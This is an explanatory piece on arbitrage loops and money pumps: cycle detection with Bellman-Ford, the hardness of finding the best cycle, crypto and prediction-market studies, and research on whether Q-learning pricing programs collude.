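A group can be exploited even if each member is perfectly consistent. The philosopher David Christensen made this point in 1991 with a "double agent" Dutch book, which Miller recounts. A husband and wife share a bank account, but he puts the chance of rain at 30 percent and she puts it at 60. A bookmaker buys a ticket from him for 30 that pays 100 if it rains, and sells her the same kind of ticket for 60. If it rains, he loses 70 and she gains 40. If it stays dry, he gains 30 and she loses 60. Either way the account loses 30, although neither of them has broken any law of probability.

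Christensen concluded that such a sure loss is not evidence that either person is irrational, since people may reasonably start from different opinions. He also observed that the loss has the same structure as a Dutch book against one person at two different times. If an agent values a ticket at 30 today and will predictably value it at 60 tomorrow, a bookmaker can buy it from the agent today and sell it back tomorrow.

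Miller is less forgiving. He compares the couple to a computer system in which two processors report different values and no trusted component can determine which is correct. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine failure. With only two parties, neither can outvote the other, and neither has a reason to defer.

A company that runs several pricing programs is in the same position as the couple, but it can make the programs agree, for example by requiring them all to use a single table of prices. Agents with different owners have no common account to protect. Each owner thinks its own bet was fair, and the weather determines which of them pays for the bookmaker's gain of 30.

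### Turning 1 X into 1.2 X

The same thing can happen with goods, and with more than two agents. Suppose one agent gives 2 Y for 1 X, another gives 1.5 Z for 1 Y, and a third gives 0.4 X for 1 Z. A middleman starts with 1 X and swaps it for 2 Y, the 2 Y for 3 Z, and the 3 Z for 1.2 X. Multiplying the rates gives the return on the whole loop:

2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The quotes alone don't show which agent loses the 0.2 X that the middleman gains, so identifying it requires outside evidence of what the goods are worth. If the first two rates are right, 1 Z is worth a third of an X, and the third agent overpays by 0.2 X for its 3 Z. If the last two rates are right, 1 X is worth only 1.67 Y, and the first agent overpays by 0.33 Y, which is also worth 0.2 X. By the same arithmetic, the losing agent could be the second.

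With three goods, the middleman can find the loop by hand. With ten goods, if each can be traded for any other, there are about 1.1 million possible loops that visit no good twice. With twenty there are about 350 quadrillion, so he needs a method that doesn't try them one by one.

### Loops as negative cycles

The first step is to draw the market as a graph, with a node for each good and an arrow, or edge, for each offer. The second is to replace every rate by minus its logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the return on a loop becomes a sum:

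| Offer | Rate | Weight (minus the natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 2 | −0.693 |
| Y to Z | 1.5 | −0.405 |
| Z to X | 0.4 | +0.916 |
| Whole loop | 1.2 | −0.182 |

A cycle makes a profit if its rates multiply to more than 1, or equivalently, if its weights add up to less than 0. Finding arbitrage therefore means finding a cycle with negative total weight. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, also detects these cycles.

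The algorithm keeps one number for each good, the lowest total weight of any chain of trades it has found so far from the starting good to that one. If the middleman starts with X, X gets 0 and the other goods get infinity, because no chain to them is known yet. It then goes through the offers one at a time. For an offer from U to V, it adds the offer's weight to U's number. If the sum is lower than V's number, it replaces V's number with the sum and records that the improvement came through U. Processing an offer this way is called relaxing the edge, and one pass relaxes every edge once.

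In the example, the first pass lowers Y to −0.693 and Z to −1.099. Then it reaches the offer from Z back to X. The sum is −1.099 + 0.916 = −0.182 (the last digits differ only through rounding), which is below 0, so X's own number falls. Converting the weights back into quantities shows what is going on:

| After pass | X | Y | Z | Most X, Y and Z obtainable from 1 X so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
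| 1 | −0.182 | −0.693 | −1.099 | 1.2, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | −0.365 | −0.875 | −1.281 | 1.44, 2.4 and 3.6 |
| 3 | −0.547 | −1.058 | −1.463 | 1.73, 2.88 and 4.32 |

Without a profitable loop, the best chain to any good would never need to visit a good twice. With n goods, it would contain at most n − 1 trades, so the numbers would stop falling after at most n − 1 passes. If any number still falls in one more pass, there is a negative cycle. Here n is 3, and the numbers fall again in the third pass. To recover the loop, the algorithm starts with a good whose number has just fallen and follows its notes on where each improvement came from until a good comes up twice. In this example, the notes lead from X back to Z, then to Y, and then to X again.

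If the third agent gave only 0.3 X for 1 Z, the loop would return 0.9. The first pass would again lower Y and Z, but the sum for X would be +0.105, so X would stay at 0. The second pass would change nothing, so the algorithm could stop. Its final numbers convert into a consistent price list in which X is worth 1, Y is worth 0.5 and Z is worth 0.333. At those prices, no agent gives away more than it receives. Every table of offers has either a profitable loop or such a price list, but not both.

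The same method can check a single agent for a money pump. If the agent pays fixed sums for its swaps, the weight of each swap is minus the payment, without logarithms. Mr S.'s three swaps weigh −25 each, so his cycle weighs −75. Researchers have since looked for preference cycles in the choices of language models.

The search is fast. Each pass handles every offer once, so n passes over m offers take about n × m steps. If every good trades against every other, m is nearly n², and the total is about n³. Sedgewick and Wayne give the same cubic running time in *Class Arbitrage*, the documentation for a program that finds loops in a table of exchange rates. They warn that rounding errors in logarithms can make the program fail on some inputs. If a loop appears to return 1.0000000001, the gain may be only a rounding error.

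### What the method leaves out

In *Computing Minimum Weight Cycles to Leverage Mispricings in Cryptocurrency Market Networks*, Bortolussi, Hoogeboom and Takes (2018) used a different algorithm to look for loops in real quotes. They took a snapshot from January 2018 of 110 currencies on 16 cryptocurrency markets. Because the same currency could have different prices on different markets, they gave each combination of currency and market its own node. The resulting graph had 243 nodes and 1,718 edges, which Bellman-Ford would need fewer than half a million relaxations to search. They report finding a number of loops that made a net profit.

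That profit was theoretical, because Bortolussi and colleagues assumed that the trader has unlimited funds already spread across the currencies, makes all the trades at once, and pays negligible fees. They argue that large investors come close to meeting these conditions. For anyone else, the gain can shrink or become a loss. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose the third agent cuts its rate from 0.4 to 0.3 while the middleman is still swapping Y for Z. His 3 Z now fetch 0.9 X, so he loses 0.1 X. If the third agent keeps its rate at 0.4 but will buy only 30 Z, he can trade no more than 10 X round the loop, and his profit is at most 2 X however much money he has.

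Percentage fees are easier to handle, since they only lower the rates. With three trades, a 5.9 percent fee on each would use up the whole 20 percent gain. A fixed charge per trade doesn't fit into the weights, because its effect depends on how much the middleman trades.

Bellman-Ford also may not return the most profitable loop. If one loop in the table gains 1 percent and another 20 percent, it may return either. Bortolussi and colleagues wanted the most profitable loop, but their algorithm required positive weights, so they in effect added the same constant to every edge. This raises the scores of longer loops more, and lower scores are treated as better. In the example the constant would be 0.693, so a two-trade loop that returned 1.05 would score 1.34 and appear better than the three-trade loop that returns 1.2, which would score 1.90. Finding the best loop is NP-hard, but a trader who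 only wants to make money can use any profitable loop the search finds, wait for the quotes to change, and search again.

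## Why the most profitable cycle is hard to find, 2002 to 2025

The proof that finding the most profitable cycle is NP-hard is short. It starts from a classic NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether a set of points joined by lines has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Such a trip is called a Hamiltonian cycle.

### Turning a puzzle into a market

Any drawing of this kind can be turned into a market in which each point is a good and each line is a pair of offers, one in each direction, that give 2 units for 1. A loop of k trades then multiplies the trader's stake by 2ᵏ. If there are n goods, with n at least three, a loop that visits no good twice can multiply the stake by at most 2ⁿ, and it reaches 2ⁿ only if it passes through every good, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast algorithm for finding the best such loop would therefore solve the puzzle too, because one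 could check whether that loop multiplies the stake by 2ⁿ.

Suppose nine goods form a three-by-three grid, each good trades only with its neighbours, and each trade doubles the trader's stake. A loop around the outside visits eight goods and multiplies the stake by 256. A loop through all nine would multiply it by 512, but no such loop exists. If the goods are coloured like a chessboard, every trade moves to the other colour, so a loop must contain an even number of goods. Nine is odd, so 256 is the best possible. This argument works for the grid, but nobody knows a fast method for finding the most profitable loop in every network of goods.

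A rate of 2 is unrealistic, though the same proof works with 1.001. More importantly, these markets are full of profitable loops. Even a swap with one neighbour and back quadruples the stake. The problem is hard only in markets that have a profitable loop, and Bellman-Ford can already find one in those markets. When a table of rates has no profitable loop, a detour that returns to its starting point never makes a gain, so ordinary shortest-route methods find the least bad loop in polynomial time.

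In a small market, a program can find the most profitable loop quickly. For each set of goods visited, it needs to remember only the best chain of trades that ends at each good. With 20 goods there are about 350 quadrillion loops, but this method takes roughly 400 million steps, or under half a second on a machine that does a billion steps a second. Each additional good more than doubles the work, so with 60 goods the same machine would need more than 100,000 years.

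### Questions with quick answers

Small changes to the question make it easy to answer. Suppose each trade takes the same time and the rates hold, so the trader wants the highest average gain per trade. A two-trade loop that returns 1.15 is then better than a three-trade loop that returns 1.2, because over six trades the first multiplies the stake by 1.15³ = 1.52 and the second by 1.2² = 1.44. A rule against visiting a good twice doesn't lower the best average the trader can get. A route that passes through a good twice splits there into two smaller loops, and at least one of them has an average at least as high as the whole route's.

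Richard Karp, whose 1972 list of hard problems includes the Hamiltonian cycle, published a fast method for the best average in 1978. It uses the same weights as Bellman-Ford, minus the logarithm of each rate. For each good v and each number of trades k, it calculates Fₖ(v), the lowest total weight of any chain of exactly k trades from the starting good to v, with repeat visits allowed. If chains from the start reach every good, the lowest average weight of any loop is

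min over v of [ max over k < n of (Fₙ(v) − Fₖ(v)) / (n − k) ].

In the earlier market with goods X, Y and Z, the only chain of three trades from X leads back to X and has a total weight of −0.182. The formula gives (−0.182 − 0) / 3 = −0.061, or an average gain of 6.3 percent per trade, which compounds to 20 percent over the loop. *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* (Smeulders, 2015) gives the running time as about n × m steps for n goods and m offers, the same as for Bellman-Ford.

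The best collection of loops that share no goods is also easy to find. Each good either stays out or leads to exactly one next good, and no two goods lead to the same one. Finding the best collection is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it in about n³ steps. This doesn't solve the original puzzle, because the best collection may consist of several small loops. For example, if six goods form two separate triangles, every good is in a loop but no loop contains all six.

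Finding the trades that make the most money is also easy if a trader can trade any fraction of a unit and every offer has a size limit. He chooses how much to trade at each offer to finish with as much X as possible, without exceeding any limit or handing over more of a good than he has coming in. The goal and constraints are all linear, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

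For example, suppose the third agent in the X, Y and Z market again buys only 30 Z, which limits the profit on the original loop to 2 X. If a fourth agent will take another 60 Z at 0.35, the middleman can also turn 20 X into 21, for a total profit of 3 X. He doesn't need a rule against visiting a good twice, because the size limits keep the profit finite. Maximizing total profit within these limits is closer to what a trader wants than finding one best loop, and it is much easier.

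### Whole lots, fixed fees and second-hand books

Linear programming no longer suffices if goods come only in whole lots. Suppose the only buyer will pay 101 for exactly 100 kilos of coffee, and sellers offer sacks of 17, 26, 35, 48 and 59 kilos at 1 per kilo. Any 100 kilos would do if the trader could split sacks, but if he can't, he needs sacks that add up to exactly 100, and only 17, 35 and 48 do. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. With whole lots, even deciding whether any profit is possible is hard, whereas with exchange rates only finding the best loop is hard.

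The same difficulty arises when securities trade in whole shares and only a limited number are for sale at each price. Fixed fees have a similar effect, since a trader must pay each one in full or not trade at all. In a bond market with fixed and percentage fees, bid-ask spreads, taxes and size limits, deciding whether a riskless profit exists is NP-hard.

In theory, these frictions hide exploits much better than the difficulty of finding the best loop does, but small cases are still easy to solve. In the coffee example, a program can list every total from 0 to 100 that the sacks seen so far can make, and update the list for each new sack. This takes about 500 steps. The problem becomes infeasible only when there are many sacks and their weights have many digits. Fees also reduce any profit, so they may protect an agent more by making exploits worthless than by making them hard to find.

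Goods that people can swap more than once add another complication. Oren and Roth (2021), in *Mechanisms for Trading Durable Goods*, study people who exchange goods such as books they have finished reading. Suppose Ann owns book Z and wants X, Bob owns X and wants Y, and Carol owns Y and wants both X and Z. In a three-way swap, each of them gets one book. But if Bob and Carol first swap X for Y, Carol can read X and then swap it with Ann for Z, so the three of them receive four books in total.

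Oren and Roth look for the plan of book swaps that gives readers as many books as possible. For one round of swaps, they find it by solving a version of the assignment problem. Over several rounds, finding the best plan is NP-hard, because each swap changes which swaps are possible next. They prove that even getting within some small margin of the best plan is NP-hard. A middleman who charged a fixed fee per book received would face the same problem. If nobody wants more than l books, the best one-round plan would still earn him at least 1/l as much as the best plan over any number of rounds.

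### Bets on who beats whom

With exchange rates, the best single loop is hard to find, although the best collection of loops is easy to find. *Betting on Permutations* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) describes a betting market where the reverse is true. People bet on the order in which candidates will finish, and an auctioneer looks for a set of bets she can accept without risking a loss. Suppose three people each offer 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1, the first if A beats B, the second if B beats C and the third if C beats A. The auctioneer collects 2.10. At most two of the tickets can pay, so she keeps at least 0.10.

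The guaranteed profit from one cycle is 1 minus the total amount by which its prices fall short of 1. In the example, that is 1 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.10. These shortfalls are never negative, so finding the best cycle is a shortest-path problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

Finding the best set of bets is NP-hard, even if the auctioneer can accept fractions of a bet. Her worst case for a given set is the ranking that makes the most bets win. Finding that ranking amounts to finding the fewest bets whose removal leaves no cycle, a well-known NP-hard problem. So even if she is given the best set, she may be unable to work out how much profit it guarantees.

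Checking one cycle at a time can also miss the profit entirely. Chen and colleagues give an example with six candidates and nine bets in which every cycle by itself loses at least 0.02 in the worst case. Accepting all nine bets guarantees a profit of 0.44, because the prices add up to 7.44 and at most seven of the bets can win under any ranking.

The number of possible bets doesn't explain the difficulty. With ten horses, there are only 90 bets of the form "A beats B". Chen and colleagues also consider bets that a horse will finish in one of a chosen set of positions, and there are 1,024 such sets for each horse. Yet an auctioneer who can accept fractions of these bets can match them optimally in polynomial time, because finding her worst case only requires assigning horses to positions, which is an easy problem to solve.

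### Money pumps in grocery receipts

Economists use the idea of a money pump to measure how inconsistent real shoppers are. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a simple example with two goods. On the first day the goods cost 1 and 2, and a shopper pays 5 for one unit of the first and two of the second. On the second day they cost 2 and 1, and she pays 5 for two of the first and one of the second. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only 4. A trader who already had the first day's basket could sell it to her on day one and buy the second day's basket. On day two the trader could sell her that basket and buy the first one again. The trader would gain 1 each day and end with the same stock.

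In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum divide the gain from such a cycle by what the shopper spent, which gives 2/10, or 20 percent, here. They applied this money pump index to two years of food purchases by 494 households in an American city. Of these, 396 made inconsistent choices at some point. The index was typically about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 a month for the average household. They couldn't rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained amounts this small.

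They had 26 observations per household, which allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles, so they checked only cycles of up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) commented on the earlier paper in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* and proved that the mean and median index over all of a shopper's cycles are computationally hard. The highest and lowest index can be calculated in polynomial time. The highest is easy for much the same reason as Karp's problem, because it measures the gain per dollar spent, and passing through the same purchase twice cannot improve the best ratio. The difficulty of calculating the mean and median affects economists who want to summarise a shopper's behaviour, but it doesn't protect the shopper, because someone trying to exploit her would look for the highest index.

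Lanier and colleagues calculate the total a trader could extract by rearranging all the purchases at once. This is another assignment problem, in which each basket is assigned to the day the trader should buy it. They also study a trader who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs. In the long run, this trader can earn as much per period as one who foresees every purchase. An agent therefore can't protect itself just by being hard to predict from day to day. The result assumes that these frequencies are stable, and a real trader would also have to pay for storage.

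### Five trades on a blockchain

Many cryptocurrency exchanges quote prices using automated market makers, programs that each hold reserves of two tokens and set the exchange rate from those reserves. The search for the most profitable cycle has to be fast because there are many tokens and their prices change often.

*RICH* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searches for the most profitable loop with a set number of trades, usually five. Each trade adds to the transaction fee, known as gas, and longer sequences are more likely to fail. Earlier research found that less than 2 percent of loops in cryptocurrency markets had more than five trades. Finding the best loop of exactly k trades is NP-hard if k can be any number, but when k is fixed at five, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the market.

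The RICH program uses a technique called colour-coding. It gives each token one of five colours at random, then searches only for loops in which all five colours differ. Such a loop cannot contain the same token twice, so the program doesn't need to store which tokens a chain has visited. It keeps only the best chain for each combination of final token and set of colours used, and there are only 32 possible sets. Then it recolours the tokens and searches again.

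A given five-token loop gets five different colours with probability 5!/5⁵, or 3.84 percent. In the standard setting of 30 colourings, the chance that the best loop does so at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0384)³⁰ ≈ 0.69.

About 118 colourings would raise this to 99 percent, at almost four times the cost.

Luo and colleagues tested RICH on six snapshots of Uniswap V2, a large exchange of this type, and compared it with four other programs. They scored each loop by the sum of its weights, so a more negative score means a higher return.

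| Tokens | RICH (seconds) | Next fastest program (seconds) | RICH's shortfall from the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,600 | 0.94 | 1.50 | 0.02% |
| 44,900 | 2.80 | 17.65 | 3.90% |
| 70,400 | 3.64 | 45.75 | 2.70% |
| 148,100 | 18.61 | 292.76 | 0.00% |
| 262,100 | 33.67 | 1,011.79 | 0.24% |
| 359,600 | 47.52 | 1,553.31 | 3.08% |

The search is fast, but the blockchain adds a new block of transactions every 12 to 15 seconds, so on the three largest snapshots, prices could have changed before the search finished.

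The profit figures are much harder to believe. The best loop in the largest snapshot scores −156.69. If the weights are natural logarithms, that loop would multiply a trader's stake by about 10⁶⁸, which is impossible. Such scores probably come from nearly empty pools, where the quoted rate applies to almost no money. The shortfalls are also larger than they look, since a 3.08 percent shortfall in score on the largest snapshot corresponds to a return about 120 times smaller. The test shows that RICH searches quickly, but not how much money anyone could have made. To estimate that, a program would have to calculate how each pool's rate worsens as the trader buys more.

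### Arbitrage on prediction markets

Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs $0.55 and the matching "no" share costs $0.42, a trader can make a Dutch book by buying both for $0.97. Traders can also make Dutch books across related markets. Suppose a share in a team winning costs $0.45, and a share in the same team not winning by more than five points costs $0.50. The pair costs $0.95 and always pays at least $1. If the team wins by one to five points, both shares pay and the trader gets $2, which bettors call hitting the middle.

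*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from these two kinds of arbitrage during the study period. Checking all combinations across two markets with n and m conditions takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ comparisons, or about a million if each market has ten. Saguillo and colleagues avoided most of this work by comparing only markets that were close in time, similar in topic and logically related, and experts helped validate the matches. Such a search may miss some opportunities, but it can evidently still find valuable ones.

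There was much less to gain in the basketball markets on the same platform. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) reconstructed the offers in 173 games from more than 75 million snapshots. During play, they found only seven opportunities within a single market, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds, and 290 across related markets, mostly in the last minutes of games, with a median return of 1.01 percent. In none of the 290 would both bets have won.

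In 76.9 percent of those 290 cases, a trader could have bought only 14.8 shares on average because so few were on offer. At roughly $1 a pair and a return of 1 percent, the profit would have been about 15 cents. A faster search might have helped a trader reach those shares before others did, but it wouldn't have increased the number available.

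## Pricing programs that learn by trial and error, 2018 to 2026

A program that sets prices usually has to charge a price to find out what it will earn, because it doesn't know how buyers and rival sellers will respond. Q-learning, which the IBM group tried on its pricebots, is a method for learning from such trials. Much of the evidence that pricing programs can collude comes from simulations of Q-learners. Several groups have reproduced the high prices in these simulations, but they disagree about why the prices stay high.

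### How a Q-learner chooses a price

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price it can charge. The entry Q(s, p) is its current estimate of the discounted profit from charging p in state s and then choosing the best-looking price in every later round. Suppose it charges p, earns a profit of π and ends up in state s′. It then updates that one entry:

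Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max over p′ of Q(s′, p′)]

Here δ is the discount factor, and α, the learning rate, is the weight given to the new evidence in the square brackets.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Each seller earns 0.34 a round if both charge 1.93, but a seller that cuts to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 0.41. Suppose a program's estimates are 6.75 for staying at 1.93 and 6.80 for cutting to 1.66. It makes the cut, earns 0.41, and reaches a state where its highest estimate is 6.20, because in the past the rival has responded with low prices. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, this round's result values the cut at 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.30. If the learning rate α is 0.15, the program's estimate for the cut falls to 0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × 6.30 =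 6.725, which is below the 6.75 for staying at 1.93.

The program would never learn this if it always charged the price that looked best, so it also has to try others. In round t, Calvano and colleagues' programs choose a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise choose the price with the highest estimate. In their main setting β is 0.000004, so about 67 percent of choices are random after 100,000 rounds, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million.

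Under mild conditions, a single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best policy, but there is no such guarantee when two Q-learners learn at the same time.

### Two sellers, fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues had two of these programs sell slightly different products. Seller 1's sales in a round are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

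and seller 2's follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither product.

The 15 available prices run in equal steps from 1.43 to 1.97. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 table entries. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the programs explored. In one intermediate setting the average was 850,000 rounds, or about 16 years for sellers that reprice every ten minutes, though prices began to rise much earlier.

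The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of α and β, and 0.85 in the main setting. In that setting, both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37 percent. In the rest, prices repeated in a cycle, usually of two rounds.

More sellers meant less collusion, but some of the decline came from the larger tables that the programs had to learn:

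| Sellers | Entries in each program's table | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 0.85 |
| 3 | about 50,000 | 0.64 |
| 4 | over 750,000 | 0.56 |

When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more exploration to suit the larger table, the profit gain rose to about 0.75. Halving one seller's cost in the two-seller market lowered the profit gain only to 0.76. Letting a seller enter and leave at random reduced the profit gain the most, to below 0.60, and made many price cuts profitable.

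Two other checks suggested that the high prices depended on retaliation. Programs with no memory can't punish a rival, and their profits were barely higher than rounding to the available prices would explain. Programs with a δ of 0.35 put little weight on future losses, and their profit gain was only 0.16.

### The impulse-response test

Calvano and colleagues tested how programs that had finished learning respond to a price cut by forcing one of them to undercut its rival for a single round. They chose the cut that would earn the most in that round if the rival didn't react. From the next round on, both programs followed their learned rules again. Economists call the resulting path of prices an impulse response.

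The rival cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut was large or small. The rival's response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Sellers that had been charging 1.78 lost an average of 3 to 4 percent of their discounted profit by undercutting.

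After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this pattern is consistent with punishment, and that a system merely returning to its resting point would be unlikely to produce it. They also found that profits were higher in settings where the rival retaliated more strongly, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Sellers that take turns

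Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, tested Q-learners in Maskin and Tirole's turn-taking market. His main case uses the same seven prices as their worked example, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a monopoly price of 0.5.

After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 pairs had reached a constant price above the competitive level, with each program playing a best response to the other. In 241 of these pairs the price was exactly 0.5. Klein then forced one program in each of those 241 pairs to cut its price. The punishment was a single turn of an Edgeworth cycle, in which prices fell for a few rounds until one seller jumped back to 0.5. The seller that had cut first lost money overall.

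With 25 prices, almost no pair of programs reached an equilibrium, and most fell into repeating Edgeworth cycles. Having more prices to choose from raises the immediate gain from undercutting. A seller that cuts from 0.5 to the next price down earns 0.222 in the seven-price market and 0.248 in the 25-price market, compared with 0.125 for staying at 0.5. This may partly explain the cycles, though Klein doesn't test it.

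A trained Q-learner doesn't randomise, unlike the sellers in Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium, so the same seller always raised its price first in Klein's cycles. The other seller profited from waiting, often earning at least half the monopoly profit. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark even though the sellers never settled on a price.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a price cut

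Calvano and colleagues' explanation requires the programs to have learned that undercutting is unprofitable. But the programs may never have properly found out whether it is. Suppose both sellers charge 1.93 and happen to try 1.66 in the same round. Each then earns 0.29 instead of 0.34, so the lower price looks worse, although a seller that cut its price alone would have earned 0.41.

*Less than meets the eye*, a 2024 talk on this problem, attributed both the high prices and the apparent punishment to simultaneous experiments and slow learning, and argued that the punishment does not cause the high prices. The same pattern could appear quickly in programs that had no memory or optimized only for immediate profit. In *Frontiers*, Hansen, Misra and Pai studied programs that ignore their rivals' prices. Prices ended up at the competitive level when demand was noisy, but without that noise the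 programs' experiments became correlated and prices could rise as far as the monopoly level.

Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated programs that operate batteries in an electricity market and suggested that imperfect exploration, rather than sophistication, could explain the programs' seemingly collusive behaviour. If so, better exploration should lower prices. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) adds that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. But in Calvano and colleagues' main market, profits tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly, so the amount of random experimentation can't be the whole explanation. It also matters whether a program can separate the effect of its own price from the effect of its rival's.

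*Artificial Collusion* objects instead that Q-learners take too long to reach collusive equilibria for the result to matter to the firm's objective. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a unit of profit 100 rounds from now is worth less than 0.006 today, so profits after hundreds of thousands of rounds are worth practically nothing. A firm with that discount factor would not pay for the training. If rounds are minutes apart, a real firm would be far more patient, but it would still face years of costly experiments unless it could train the program in a simulation first.

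In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They try to separate genuine collusion from spurious cases and still classify the 2020 result as genuine, partly because of the impulse responses.

### Separating the partners

Firms that train their programs in simulations will later run them against programs trained elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues simulated this by pairing their trained programs with new partners. They stopped the random exploration but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, 40,000 rounds take about nine months.

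Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the exercise in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, but stopped the programs from learning after training. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each in Calvano and colleagues' market, then froze the programs' tables. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. The original pairs averaged 0.669, while 2,000 random matches between programs from different pairs averaged 0.134. Matching only programs that had converged to the same price barely changed the average, which was 0.138.

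These price scores closely match Calvano and colleagues' profit gains when converted to the same measure, although the raw scores are lower. If both sellers charge a price that scores 0.669, the demand formula gives a profit gain of about 0.87. A score of 0.134 gives about 0.22, near the level to which the re-matched programs fell in the original experiment. In both studies, then, a trained program couldn't simply resume its high price with a program it hadn't trained with.

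The original partners may still have been colluding, since two managers with a private understanding might also fail to coordinate with someone new. But the result shows that a seller can't buy a trained program of this kind and expect it to collude with new rivals right away.

### The frozen-policy audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used the frozen programs to examine the punishment itself. They first replicated the results of the original impulse-response test. When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 946.

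Next they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price below its usual level, on average to about 1.51, and prices then returned as before. This doesn't rule out deterrence, because a punishment rule may react to any unexpected price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede. But it would be odd for a cartel member to start a price war because its partner raised its price. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response in this market.

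The return to high prices turned out to be weak evidence of cooperation. Because each frozen program's next price depends only on the last two prices, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could trace the prices that would follow from all 225 states. In 914 pairs, every state led back to the same price pattern, so prices would recover after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had found recovery from every state in 92 percent of sessions and took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

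Both readings fit the results, since a well-designed rule that punishes and then forgives would also lead back to the starting prices from every state. Even pairs of random tables returned to their starting prices in 70 percent of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with five for the trained pairs. The return to starting prices is therefore weak evidence that the programs deter undercutting.

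Another test paired each program with an opponent that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then a low price forever after. Of 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut the opponent within four rounds. The programs had never met such an opponent in training, so the result mainly shows that they had no general understanding of retaliation, not how they would respond to a threat from their training partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-built punishment rules that fit in the same 225-row table, so the table's size didn't prevent the programs from learning such rules.

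The most serious evidence against deterrence comes from calculating each program's best response to a partner whose rule is held fixed. The impulse-response test considers only one price cut followed by a return to the learned rule, but an opponent could plan a whole sequence of prices around the partner's reactions. On average, the best such plan earned 17.5 percent more than the program's own rule. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. If these figures hold, the high prices last because neither program tries the plans that would undermine them.

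They are hard to reconcile with the original study. In its main setting, about half the sessions ended with both programs playing a best response along their usual path, and the average loss was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues measured only the gain from changing a single price. This explanation may be incomplete, because Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's final strategy, which should include longer sequences of price changes.

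Differences in training probably matter too. The audit stopped training after a fixed two million rounds and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to establish how exploitable fully trained programs are, but that gain is still far larger than 0.2 percent.

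None of this eliminates the high prices. They also persisted with a finer price grid, although on a fixed training budget the average score fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

### High prices with no threat to carry out

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that near-monopoly prices can arise without a mistake and without either seller's program encoding a threat. Earlier debate had assumed that high prices needed either retaliation or a mistake. In their model, one seller commits to a learning program and the other then chooses its prices with that program in mind. The learner has low regret, which means that over time it earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned against the same sequence of rival prices.

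The earlier market of 100 buyers, with a cost of 4 and a maximum price of 10, gives a feel for how this works. Suppose the second seller charges 7 in half the rounds and 10 in the other half, at random, and never reacts to the first seller. The first seller's average profit per round then depends on its own price:

| First seller's price | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 100 | 200 | 225 | 200 | 250 | 150 |

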